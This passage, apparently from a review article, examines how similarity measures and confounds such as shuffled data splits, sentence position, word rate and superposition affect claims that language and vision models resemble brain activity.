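where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Researchers routinely treat RSA and CKA as separate methods, as The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out, but with suitable centring they are mathematically equivalent. A high score on both is therefore hardly two pieces of evidence.

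One-to-one matching assigns each model unit to the brain unit it most resembles. Soft matching extends this to systems with different numbers of units by letting one unit divide its match among several units in the other system.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | Each voxel's response with a weighted sum of model activations | Mixing or stretching of the model's units, and any information that only the model has |
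| RSA | Dissimilarities between pairs of stimuli | Which units carry the information |
| Linear CKA | Relations among the stimuli | Rotation of the activation space and overall scale |
| One-to-one or soft matching | Responses of individual units | The order of the units |

These measures can give different results for the same models, as an invented example shows. Two brain units respond to four pictures with (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Model A produces the same pattern rotated by 45 degrees, so each of its units mixes the two brain units. Model B has the same units as the brain, but the first responds ten times as strongly. A regression can undo either change, so it predicts the brain perfectly from both models. CKA gives model A a score of 1 and model B about 0.71, because the stretching changes which pictures are far apart. One-to-one matching by correlation gives model A about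 0.71 and model B 1.

Even the stricter measures can miss large differences in how a network is organised. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a training objective to change how the units were organised. RSA, CKA and a measure based on the best rotation showed no significant change, yet the networks differed in how their units were wired together and how well they handled unfamiliar images.

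### How the choice of measure changes the result

Such disagreements are common with real data. Soni and colleagues reported in 2024 that different measures rank the same models inconsistently, and Höfling and colleagues cite this among their reasons for doubting such rankings. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared recurrent networks with electrode recordings from monkeys. Which networks were closest to the recordings depended on the measure, and so did whether the networks were closer than altered copies of the recordings.

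The choice of measure can also change which part of the brain a model appears to resemble. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared vision models with the ventral, lateral and dorsal pathways of the human visual system. Linear prediction gave correlations of 0.180, 0.179 and 0.232 respectively, all well above an untrained network. A measure sensitive to the individual components of the activity gave 0.187, 0.047 and 0.058, and the last two were close to the untrained level. By this second measure, the models resemble mainly the ventral pathway, which is the one most associated with recognising objects, the task the models were trained on.

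In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested several similarity measures on a problem with a known answer. They took 35 vision models and checked whether each measure rated models with the same architecture and type of training as more similar to each other than to the other models. RSA separated these families best, by 3.95 standard deviations, followed by CKA at 3.91 and soft matching at 3.59. Linear prediction did worse, and it was also worse at telling brain regions apart across four people. This is a reasonable argument against relying on linear prediction alone, but it doesn't show that RSA is the best guide to brain-likeness, since a measure could be very sensitive to differences in architecture that have no bearing on the brain.

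*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes comparing models with brains using the strictest type of mapping that still works between two animals of the same species, on the grounds that a model shouldn't have to resemble an animal more closely than another animal does.

Some results hold across different measures. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that the dimensions many vision networks share are also the most brain-like, whether tested with ridge regression, unpenalised regression or one-to-one matching.

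In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) go further, arguing that the choice of measure matters little on hard enough tasks. They prove that if a linear map relates two networks exactly at two successive layers, the units that the task requires at the first of those layers must match one to one. The proof depends on the non-linear step between layers. A common version sets negative values to zero, which puts a kink in the network's response wherever a unit's input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove a kink. The share of matched units is at least $m/d$, where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the fewest units with which a network of that design can solve the task. If the task requires at least 800 units in a layer of 1,000, at least 80 per cent must match.

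The theorem is about pairs of artificial networks with few spare units, and nobody has shown that brains or large language models have few spare units. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions for approximate matches, but a correlation of 0.18 between a model and a brain region is a very loose match. The conflicting results for the three visual pathways suggest that current comparisons don't meet the theorem's conditions.

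### The early findings on language models

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) did the most to establish these comparisons for language. It compared 43 language models with fMRI and electrode recordings. The best transformers predicted nearly all the explainable variance in one set of responses to sentences, and they outperformed GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same list of numbers in every context. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language network is adapted for prediction. Later researchers, however, traced part of the high scores to simpler properties of the stimuli.

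*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation for the link with next-word prediction. A network that learns to predict words may discover language features useful for many purposes, and the brain could have those features without predicting words in the same way. In one result that fits this account, reviewed by López-Cardona and colleagues, some of the match in language regions remained after researchers controlled for prediction accuracy and word-level information.

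The other early finding was that the middle layers of a language model usually predict brain responses better than the first or last layers. Toneva and Wehbe reported this in 2019, and Caucheteux and King in 2022. Middle layers also often do best on other tests of a language model's representations, so the pattern is not specific to brains. One plausible reason is that the last layers are specialised for choosing the next token.

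*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) extended the finding to conversation. Seven Japanese speakers in a scanner talked freely with a partner outside it. The researchers fitted separate encoding models for speaking and listening, using three language models of 8 to 21 billion parameters. In the main model, a version of Llama 3.1, the middle layers gave the best predictions across the cortex for both. Predictions also improved with every increase in context, up to the 32-second maximum tested.

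Nakagi and colleagues then removed particular kinds of information from the model's activations. At layer 13, removing information about which words occurred reduced the score by 42 per cent for speaking and 34 per cent for listening. Removing information about utterance length reduced it by only about 8 per cent. These kinds of information overlap, so the percentages can't be added, but word choice accounts for much of the match.

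The dialogue study and the cross-lingual study disagree on whether a layer's dimensionality is related to how well it predicts brain responses. In the dialogue study, layers whose activations effectively occupied more dimensions tended to predict better, provided the model had at least four seconds of context. The cross-lingual study found no such relation, but it used a much smaller model and estimated the number of dimensions differently, so the conflict may come from the methods. A correlation across layers is also weak evidence that dimensionality causes better prediction, because any two quantities that rise and fall with depth will correlate. The cross-lingual study also describes its scores across layers inconsistently. It calls them U-shaped, which would put the lowest scores in the middle layers, but it also refers to the middle layers' superior performance.

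### Whether larger and more capable models fit better

In vision, networks that perform better on their tasks no longer reliably match the brain better, though Yamins and Nayebi still present the link between performance and match as a core result of the field. Linsley and colleagues found that the trend had reversed for the strongest networks, and Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026), in *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, describe recent work with the same result for the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level area for recognising objects. More training images don't necessarily help either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites a large study in which training on a much larger version of ImageNet brought no significant gain, while training on images of objects worked much better than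 training on images of only places or faces.

Many vision models now tie for best at predicting brain responses. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 models with brain recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. The V-JEPA 2 family, which learns from unlabelled video, had the highest scores overall. But models with other designs, training data and objectives scored so close to it in most brain regions that the differences could have come from the choice of participants. The tied models' scores differed sharply on a further test of whether a model matched to one brain region also had that region's pattern of similarity to all the others.

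The fitting step may help explain the ties. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), training a network on images raised the explained variance in the inferior temporal cortex by 57 per cent, and fitting its features to the brain data improved the match by 124 per cent. If fitting contributes that much, networks with quite different features can get similar scores.

López-Cardona and colleagues describe three studies in which larger language models predicted brain responses better. In one of them, prediction rose with the logarithm of model size. They also report that Lin and colleagues identified a confound, because larger models have longer activation vectors, which give the regression more predictors. When Lin and colleagues controlled for this with untrained models of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or reversed.

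More recent results from Oota and colleagues suggest that the gains from larger models level off early. They tested three families of language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain responses as well as those with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion were clearly worse. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average difference in normalised score between the 3-billion and 14-billion models was 0.000, and both scored 0.07 higher than the 1.5-billion model. Storing the weights at lower precision usually left the brain score intact, even though it made the models worse at syntax and discourse.

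The plateau may partly reflect the 20-word limit on context. Larger models might make better use of long passages, and the results from *TRIBE* and the dialogue study suggest that context far beyond 20 words carries information relevant to the brain. An experiment that varied both model size and context length could settle this. *TRIBE* also improved steadily with more brain recordings, so additional recordings may currently improve predictions more than a larger language model would.

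Surprisal from larger models predicts brain responses less well. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found this in two fMRI datasets, although in one analysis the trend was statistically significant in only one of them. Earlier research had found the same for reading times. This doesn't conflict with the results on activations, because surprisal reduces everything the model computes about a word to a single number.

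### Layer order and the order of brain processing

If a model processes information in the same order as the brain, its early layers should best predict the areas that receive the input first, and its later layers the areas further along. Vision models broadly fit this pattern. Yamins and Nayebi summarise many studies in which early layers best matched the first visual area of the cortex, middle layers intermediate areas, and later layers the inferior temporal cortex. They consider this good evidence that the match doesn't come only from having many activations to choose from. The pattern is weaker outside the ventral pathway, according to *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*.

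Whether a model's layers follow the order of the brain's visual areas seems to depend on the model's input. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared vision and language models with the brain responses of people looking at scenes. The vision models received the images, and their layers followed the order of visual areas from the back of the brain forwards. The language models received captions, and their match with the brain rose in the early layers and then levelled off, without following that order.

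For people listening to language, the evidence is divided. Several earlier studies found that deeper layers best predicted higher-level regions, such as the angular gyrus and parts of the frontal cortex. The cross-lingual study tested this with multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model, and brain recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. It divided the brain into 416 regions and compared every pair of layers in each one. For most pairs, the scores in most regions didn't differ significantly. The best layer for each region was fairly stable when the researchers resampled the participants within a language, but the regions where it was stable differed between languages. GPT-2 gave similar results in English. Mistral, a larger model, showed clearer differences between layers, but still no progression from sensory to higher-level areas.

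CKA showed that the activations changed steadily with depth, so the layers were not simply copies of one another. The study suggests that information about word meanings persists through all the layers and produces much of the score. Consistent with this, FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, predicted brain responses as well as multilingual BERT or better. Context still contributed something, since BERT's final layer explained variance in 46 regions that its context-free input layer did not. Context might also matter more for a harder text than *The Little Prince*, which is a simple story.

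The dialogue study doesn't show a clean progression either. While people listened, scores in the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, were high at every layer, and in the main model they tended to rise again near the output. If the order of the layers strictly matched the order of processing in the brain, these scores would peak in the early layers. But a text model's input is already divided into words, so the model may have no stage that corresponds to the analysis of sound.

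fMRI may also be too slow to settle the question. The proposed order is a sequence in time, and a listener's brain could pass through most of it within a second of hearing a word, well inside the delay of the blood signal. The cross-lingual study acknowledges that researchers using surface electrodes and MEG have reported a match between the order of layers and the timing of brain activity. Those results and the negative fMRI results could both be correct if successive stages of processing take place in largely the same regions.

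## Ruling out timing, word rate and other false explanations

Because the blood signal changes slowly, it is also easy to overestimate how well a model predicts the brain. If researchers randomly assign time points to the training and test sets, most test points have close neighbours in the training set, and their signals are similar partly for reasons unrelated to the words. The regression can then score well by using information about which part of the recording a test point came from.

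### Shuffled splits

Suppose a person reads two passages of four sentences each. One voxel's responses are 5, 6, 7 and 6 during the first passage and 1, 2, 3 and 2 during the second. The only predictor is a label for the passage, with no information about the words. If researchers hold out one sentence at a time, the regression predicts the average of the other three sentences in its passage. The predictions are 6.33, 6, 5.67 and 6, then 2.33, 2, 1.67 and 2, and they correlate with the real responses at 0.90. If researchers hold out a whole passage instead, its label is missing from the training data, so the regression predicts the same value for all four sentences and explains none of the differences between them.

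A language model's activations contain something like this label, because neighbouring sentences share a topic and much of their preceding text. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (*Nature Communications*, April 2026). They reanalysed the three datasets behind the influential comparison by Schrimpf and colleagues: a passage dataset (fMRI, ten people reading), a sentence dataset (surface electrodes, five people reading) and a story dataset (fMRI, five people listening). They tested 45 models, 36 of them from the original comparison, and concentrated on GPT2-XL, which had performed best on the passage dataset.

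They also built a predictor that contained only timing. They gave each sentence, word or scan its own column of numbers, then blurred the numbers within each passage, sentence or story, so that neighbouring moments had similar values and separate passages had nothing in common. With shuffled splits, this predictor did about as well as GPT2-XL, or better, on all three datasets. With contiguous splits, which keep each passage, sentence or story entirely in the training or the test set, it necessarily scored zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

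To find out whether the two predictors explained the same part of the brain signal, Hadidi and colleagues fitted them separately and together. The share of the model's predictive power that a simpler control accounts for is

$$\Omega = \left[1-\max\left(\frac{R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{control}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}},\,0\right)\right]\times 100\%$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained in held-out data. If the control alone explains 0.030, the model alone 0.035 and both together 0.037, the model adds 0.007. That is a fifth of its own 0.035, so the control accounts for 80 per cent. With shuffled splits, timing accounted for over 80 per cent of GPT2-XL's predictive power on the passages, over 50 per cent on the sentences and nearly all of it on the stories. Some of this overlap may be linguistic, since sentences in one passage also resemble each other in meaning, but a shuffled split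 can't separate the two.

Shuffling also changed which layers and models looked most like the brain. On the passages, GPT2-XL's early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, while its middle layers did best with contiguous ones. The two layer profiles were negatively correlated (−0.60 to −0.86). The best-known result from these datasets is that models that are better at predicting the next word also predict the brain better. With contiguous splits, this link was significant only when the comparison included GloVe and word2vec, whose static word vectors ignore context. It was not reliable among models that use context.

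### How the activations are extracted

The passage dataset has one brain response per sentence, but a language model produces a set of activations for every token. Researchers have to reduce these to one set per sentence, and many use only the activations from the last token, which in these sentences is always the full stop. Hadidi and colleagues compared this with averaging or summing the activations over the whole sentence.

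When each sentence was represented by its last token, models that read only from left to right significantly outperformed models that read in both directions in 51.1 per cent of pairwise comparisons on the passages. With the mean or the sum of the tokens, the figure was below 10 per cent. A plausible reason is that only the last token in a left-to-right model can draw on the whole sentence, so the model's summary of the sentence has to be there, whereas in a bidirectional model it could be at any token. The apparent advantage of GPT-style models, which Schrimpf and colleagues had taken as a sign that they were more brain-like, thus came partly from using the last token instead of the mean or the sum.

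### Position, word rate and untrained models

Contiguous splits remove the benefit of having a test sentence's neighbours in the training set, but they don't remove patterns that recur in every passage. If the brain responds differently to the first sentence of a passage than to the last, a regression can learn this from the training passages and apply it to new ones. It can also learn any response to sentence length, which determined the word rate because readers saw each sentence for four seconds.

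Hadidi and colleagues therefore tested control features that encoded only position and, for the fMRI datasets, word rate. With contiguous splits, these features did as well as static word vectors on the passages, about as well as the contextual models on the sentences, and better than the contextual models on the stories. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's predictive power such features explained. For the trained model on the passages, the features also included GloVe word vectors.

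| Dataset | Trained GPT2-XL | Untrained GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | Over 85% | Over 98% |
| Sentences | Over 80% | Over 98% |
| Stories | Nearly 100% | Over 98% |

Adding the trained model to the control features significantly improved predictions in about 3.4 per cent of voxels for the passages, 4.7 per cent of electrodes for the sentences, and none of the brain regions for the stories. Three other language models gave similar results.

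*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint by the same group, added features one at a time to find what explained the remaining match. Sentence position and length accounted for 39 per cent of GPT2-XL's predictive power in one passage experiment and 61 per cent in the other. Adding static word vectors raised this to 81 and 90 per cent, so most of the match could be explained by a sentence's position, its length and the words it contained. Adding vectors that distinguish word senses, such as a computer mouse from the animal, raised it to 86 and 93 per cent, and adding a measure of syntax raised it to 90 and 98 per cent.

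The result for the untrained model matters because such a network has learned nothing about language. Several studies had found that transformers with random weights still predict brain responses surprisingly well. Feghhi and colleagues attributed this to sentence length and position, a simpler explanation than some researchers' conclusion that the transformer design is itself brain-like. A non-linear step in the first layer gives every token's activations a positive average, so their sum grows with the number of words. The vectors that mark position are random but fixed for each position, so sentences in the same place in a passage get similar activations. The regression can extract both properties from the 1,600 activations.

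AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues propose instead, in *The LLM Language Network*, that untrained models match the brain because they integrate context. They used five brain datasets, while Hadidi and colleagues tested one untrained model, GPT2-XL, on three, so the disagreement isn't settled for other data. But on those three, adding the untrained model to position and word rate didn't significantly improve predictions in any voxel, electrode or region, so there was no further match for context integration to explain.

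### What survives the reanalysis

Some of the match between language models and brain responses remains after these controls. On all three datasets, models that use context still predicted brain responses better than static word vectors did. On the passages, GPT2-XL also predicted them significantly better than position, word rate and GloVe combined, for two of the three ways of extracting its activations.

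The control features may also predict brain activity that reflects real language processing. In the sentence dataset, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. A feature that counts words and a model that tracks meaning will both predict this rise, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate the two explanations. The datasets are also small and noisy, which puts a model with thousands of activations at a disadvantage against a handful of control features.

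Their conclusions apply only to these three datasets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other language datasets, only one had shuffled its splits. Studies with more data and longer, more natural stories often find that models that are better at predicting the next word are also better at predicting brain activity. The journal article also makes a softer claim than the 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. The preprint attributed the theoretically interesting connections on these datasets largely to fragile methods and confounds, while the journal article says that "some apparent alignment" arose this way.

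### Brain activity before a word begins

Timing can mislead even when the splits are contiguous and the recordings are fast. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used a word's vector to predict electrode recordings made before the listener heard that word, and did better than chance up to 800 milliseconds in advance. This looked like direct evidence that the brain, like a language model, predicts the next word.

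Neighbouring words carry information about each other. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the brain predicts nothing. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They first reproduced the finding that the vector for an upcoming word predicts brain activity before the word is heard, using MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They then ran the same analysis on the sound of the audiobook, which cannot predict anything. The vector for an upcoming word also predicted the sound that preceded it, and did so better when the word was easy to guess, as in the brain data. Even random vectors, which identify each word but contain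 nothing about its meaning, produced the early effect.

The result remained after two corrections: deleting repeated word pairs, and subtracting from each word's vector everything that the previous word's vector could predict. The second correction removes the dependencies from the vectors but not from the sound, so the regression learns them again from there. In a second dataset, in which 27 people listened to computer-generated speech, the advantage for easily guessed words was missing from both the sound and the brain recordings, as expected if the stimulus produces the effect. Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that the brain predicts words, and there is other evidence that it does. They suggest that early encoding would count as evidence if it exceeded what the stimulus alone can produce, which it did not in their data.

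### Whether the match is specific to language

If confounds produced the whole match, it shouldn't matter what a model had learned. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) compared language models with three models of similar design trained on protein sequences. On 243 sentences from the passage dataset, the protein models had normalised scores of at most 0.03, while the weakest language model scored 0.23, so a regression evidently can't get a high score from just any large transformer.

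The comparison does not isolate knowledge of language. A protein model's vocabulary consists of amino acids, so it receives English sentences in garbled form and may not register even their simplest properties. Parra also used five-fold cross-validation without stating whether sentences from the same passage stayed in the same fold. Scores barely changed when Parra compressed each brain recording from about 200,000 numbers to 50, but the models' activations kept all their dimensions, so this check does not address the flexibility of the predictors. Deleting the models' information about word order lowered scores by up to 0.4, which might reflect the loss of sentence structure, the loss of simple position signals, or general damage to models that had learned to rely on that information.

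In a follow-up, *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) avoids the vocabulary problem by training 25 small GPT-2 models with the same vocabulary, five on simple English stories and 20 on four kinds of computer code. Three more models were left untrained, with random weights. The splits kept related sentences together, except in a dataset of 1,000 unconnected sentences. The table gives raw correlations, averaged over all 12 layers.

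| Dataset | Random weights | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Unconnected sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Sentences (electrodes) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On the passages and the unconnected sentences, models trained on English did significantly better than models trained on code. Position and sentence length are unlikely to explain this, because all the models processed the same sentences with the same design. But on the passages, models with random weights scored about half as high as models trained on English. The advantage of English over random weights was not significant on any dataset after correction for multiple tests, partly because there were only three random models. On the other two datasets, training on English made little or no difference.

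Parra also retrained models on stories in which an invented word consistently replaced each content word. These models scored about the same on the passages as models trained on the original stories (0.115 and 0.107), so a good match doesn't require familiarity with the content words in the test sentences. Shuffling the word order during training made no detectable difference either. It is still unknown which regularities of English produce the gain. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) found that, across three languages and seven models, the match with the brain followed the languages in a model's training data and not the grammatical similarity between languages.

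### Which words the predictions depend on

Tracing a brain score back to the words in the text is another way to find out what the score reflects. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, did this with five language models and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They connected each model to a regression that predicted the brain response, then calculated how strongly the error in that prediction depended on each preceding word. They did the same for the model's error in predicting the next word.

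Next-word prediction and brain prediction relied on largely different words. Proietti and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of words important for both tasks divided by the number important for either. Two sets of ten words that shared three would have an overlap of 3/17, or about 0.18. For the words that made up the top 10 per cent of importance, the overlap was about 0.16, which is low but well above chance. Next-word prediction relied more on words that mattered for syntax, while brain prediction relied more on words that carried meaning or marked who was speaking and acting. Brain scores therefore seem to depend on more than the information a model needs to predict the next word.

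This is indirect evidence against a purely low-level explanation. The method shows which words the brain prediction is sensitive to, but not which properties of those words matter, and the analysis did not first remove the effects of position or word length. The brain prediction was also more sensitive to recent words, but this may be partly because the regression received activations only for words shown in about the last eight seconds.

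### A procedure for testing a brain score

These results suggest a sequence of controls for testing whether a model predicts brain responses because of what it represents. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a strict set of such tests, and none of the language models it tested passed.

| Step | What to do | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous splits | Keep whole passages, stories or scanning runs together | Scores from recognising neighbouring moments |
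| Control features alone | Predict the brain from position, word rate and, for speech, sound | Scores that need no language model |
| Untrained model | Use the same design and vocabulary with several sets of random weights | Credit for the design or the number of predictors |
| Mismatched activations | Refit the regression with activations from another story, or from a distant part of the same one | Scores from slow trends common to all recordings |
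| Unique variance | Compare control features alone with control features plus the model | Everything the listed control features can explain |

Shifting the activations by a word or two is not enough to create a mismatch, because a word's vector also contains information about its neighbours, as the Sherlock Holmes recordings show. The score would therefore stay above zero even if the original match were genuine. A shift of several minutes breaks the link with the words but preserves the smoothness of the activations over time.

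To measure unique variance, researchers should give the control features and the model's activations separate ridge penalties. With a single penalty, the regression may rely on the 1,600 activations rather than the four position features, and information that the control features also contain will be attributed to the model. The unique variance is then $R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{control}}$ on held-out data, or 0.007 in the earlier example. This estimate is cautious because it assigns to the control features everything they share with the model, including any meaning that builds up with position. But it corrects only for the control features that researchers include. Without word length in the baseline, for example, the misleading match that Toneva's group found in the auditory cortex would have counted as unique to the model.

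## Why standard similarity measures can hide shared features

A similarity score can also be too low when two systems represent the same features but spread them over their units differently, because most measures compare the units. Superposition, the encoding of more features than a layer has units, makes such differences hard to avoid. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far superposition lowers the scores of the standard measures.

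### What the measures compare

Let $z$ be the strengths of $n$ features for one stimulus. A system with $m$ units, fewer than $n$, has the activity

$$y = Az$$

where each column of the matrix $A$ is the direction of one feature. Two systems, a and b, share the same $z$ but have their own matrices, $A_a$ and $A_b$.

RSA and linear CKA both depend on how similar a system's activity is for each pair of stimuli. If the dot product measures this similarity, then for stimuli $i$ and $j$ it is

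$$y_i^\top y_j = z_i^\top A^\top A z_j = z_i^\top G z_j, \qquad G = A^\top A$$

Each entry of the Gram matrix $G$ is the dot product of two feature directions, so it measures how much those features overlap in the units. If all the directions had length one and were at right angles to each other, $G$ would be the identity matrix, and the similarity of the activity would equal the similarity of the features. With more features than units, the directions can't all be at right angles.

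RSA correlates these similarities between the two systems. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and the stimuli are independent of one another. The average of $z_j z_j^\top$ is then the identity matrix, so the average product of the two systems' similarities is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z_i^\top G_a z_j)(z_j^\top G_b z_i)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^\top G_a G_b z_i\right] = \mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)$$

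where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\mathrm{RSA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

With many stimuli, linear CKA approaches the same value. The formula no longer contains $z$, so when two systems share all their features, the score depends only on how each system arranges them.

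The earlier layer with two units and three features is a small example. Its directions for "people", "scenery" and "questions" have pairwise dot products of −0.5. Suppose another layer uses (1, 0) for people, (−1, 0) for scenery and (0, 1) for questions. If no sentence has more than one of these properties, a decoder can recover all three exactly from either layer. But $\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$ is 4, while $\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)$ are 4.5 and 5, so the score is $4/\sqrt{22.5}$, or 0.84. Rotating the original directions would preserve every dot product and give a score of 1.

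### One thousand features in 100 units

The score can fall much further when there are many features. Suppose two systems share 1,000 features, each has 100 units, and every entry of both matrices is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. $\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $A_bA_a^\top$. That matrix has $m^2$ entries, and each is a sum of $n$ independent products with variance one, so the expected total is $m^2n$. The expected value of $\mathrm{Tr}(G^2)$ for either system is $mn(m+n+1)$. The expected similarity is therefore approximately

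$$\frac{m^2n}{mn(m+n+1)} = \frac{m}{m+n+1} = \frac{100}{1{,}101} \approx 0.09$$

although the two systems have exactly the same features.

Linear regression does little better. It can undo a rotation, but here the units of system a contain 100 weighted sums of the features, and the units of system b contain 100 different ones. On average, a regression from a's units can explain only a tenth of the variance in b's, a correlation of about 0.32. Liu and colleagues checked their formulas in simulations with 1,000 features and 200 pairs of random matrices at each setting. The scores closely matched the predictions for all three measures.

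### Whether the features are still recoverable

The low score would be fair if the compression had destroyed the features. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, shows that it need not. If at most $k$ of the $n$ features are active at once, a random Gaussian matrix will, with high probability, allow exact recovery when

$$m \geq C\,k\ln(n/k)$$

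The value of the constant $C$ is not known in general, so Liu and colleagues use $k\ln(n/k)$ as a convenient unit and warn that the true threshold may differ. With 1,000 features and 100 units, a $C$ of 1 would allow up to 27 active features, while a $C$ of 2 would allow only 11.

The similarity formula doesn't include $k$, the number of features active at a time. It predicts a score of 0.09 both when $k$ is 5 and the features are probably recoverable, and when $k$ is 500 and they are not. Researchers therefore can't tell from a low score whether the features have been lost.

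Exact recovery also needs a non-linear procedure that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that making every feature readable as a weighted sum takes many more units. The number needed grows roughly with the square of $k$, the number of active features, whereas for non-linear recovery it grows roughly in proportion to $k$. Adding an offset and an activation function to the weighted sum barely reduces the number. A unit in the next layer computes roughly this, so a feature could be recoverable in principle but unavailable to that layer in a single step. Two systems might both contain such a feature without either using it, so they would share it only in a weak sense.

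### When systems that share fewer features score higher

Compression can also cause similarity scores to rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a reference system has 1,000 features in 450 units. A small model has the same 1,000 features in 150 units. A large model has 1,000 features in 450 units, but shares only 700 of them with the reference. With independent Gaussian matrices, the expected similarity to the reference is about 0.20 for the small model and 0.22 for the large one, so the large model scores higher even though it shares fewer features.

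Liu and colleagues call this rank inversion. They found it in simulations where pairs of systems shared 70 to 100 per cent of their features and 5 to 20 per cent of the features were active. If the reference system were a brain, a researcher who ranked models by their scores could choose the wrong one.

Superposition might explain some trends in brain scores, but it is flexible enough to fit both improvement and stagnation. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models align better because they compress their features less. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, speculate that brain prediction stops improving in the highest-performing models because those models have more superposition. Both could be right, since a more capable model may have more units and also more features to fit into them. Showing that superposition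 explains a particular rise or fall would require measuring how compressed the features are in those models.

### Matching one unit at a time

One-to-one matching is even more sensitive to how features are arranged. In an example from Longon and colleagues, each unit in one system carries a single feature, while a unit in the other mixes three uncorrelated features equally. If the features have a variance of one, the mixed unit's standardised response is $(f_1+f_2+f_3)/\sqrt{3}$. Its correlation with the unit that carries only $f_1$ is

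$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

A unit that mixes $q$ features equally correlates at $1/\sqrt{q}$ with a unit that carries one of them. The correlation also falls when both systems mix features but group them differently. For example, if one system's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best-matched units share one feature and correlate at 0.5.

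Two systems can score low on one-to-one matching without superposition. The rotated model in the earlier four-picture example scored 0.71, or $1/\sqrt{2}$, even though it had two units for its two features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also lists rotation among the reasons a unit can respond to several features without superposition. If two systems score low on one-to-one matching but high on CKA, they may therefore differ only in how their units mix features.

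### Tests on features that researchers chose themselves

In theory, replacing the units with the recovered features should restore the match. Longon and colleagues tested this in small networks that compressed 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Each feature had a 10 per cent chance of being active. For each size, they trained two networks from different random starting values and inspected the weights, which show directly how each feature maps onto the units. The two networks arranged their shared features differently, and for almost every unit, the best match in the other network correlated below 0.5.

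They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network and compared the SAE features instead of the units. The soft-matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units. With 32 units, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, and the score came close to 1. With eight units, the score fell, probably because the two networks had few features in common.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,024 artificial features. An SAE that could learn from the true features restored a nearly perfect match whenever there were more than about $k\ln(n/k)$ units. SAEs that received only the systems' activity did somewhat worse, but still far better than comparing the raw activity. However, the researchers gave these SAEs the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, and nobody knows either number for a real network or a brain.

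### Image networks and human visual cortex

For real networks, Longon and colleagues used two image classifiers, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They trained two copies of each from different random starting values, then compared corresponding layers using 50,000 images.

| Comparison between two copies | Effect of replacing units with SAE features |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, intermediate layer, soft matching | Fell |
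| ResNet50, deep layer, soft matching | Rose |
| Vision transformer, intermediate layer, soft matching | Rose |
| Vision transformer, deep layer, soft matching | Rose, by more |
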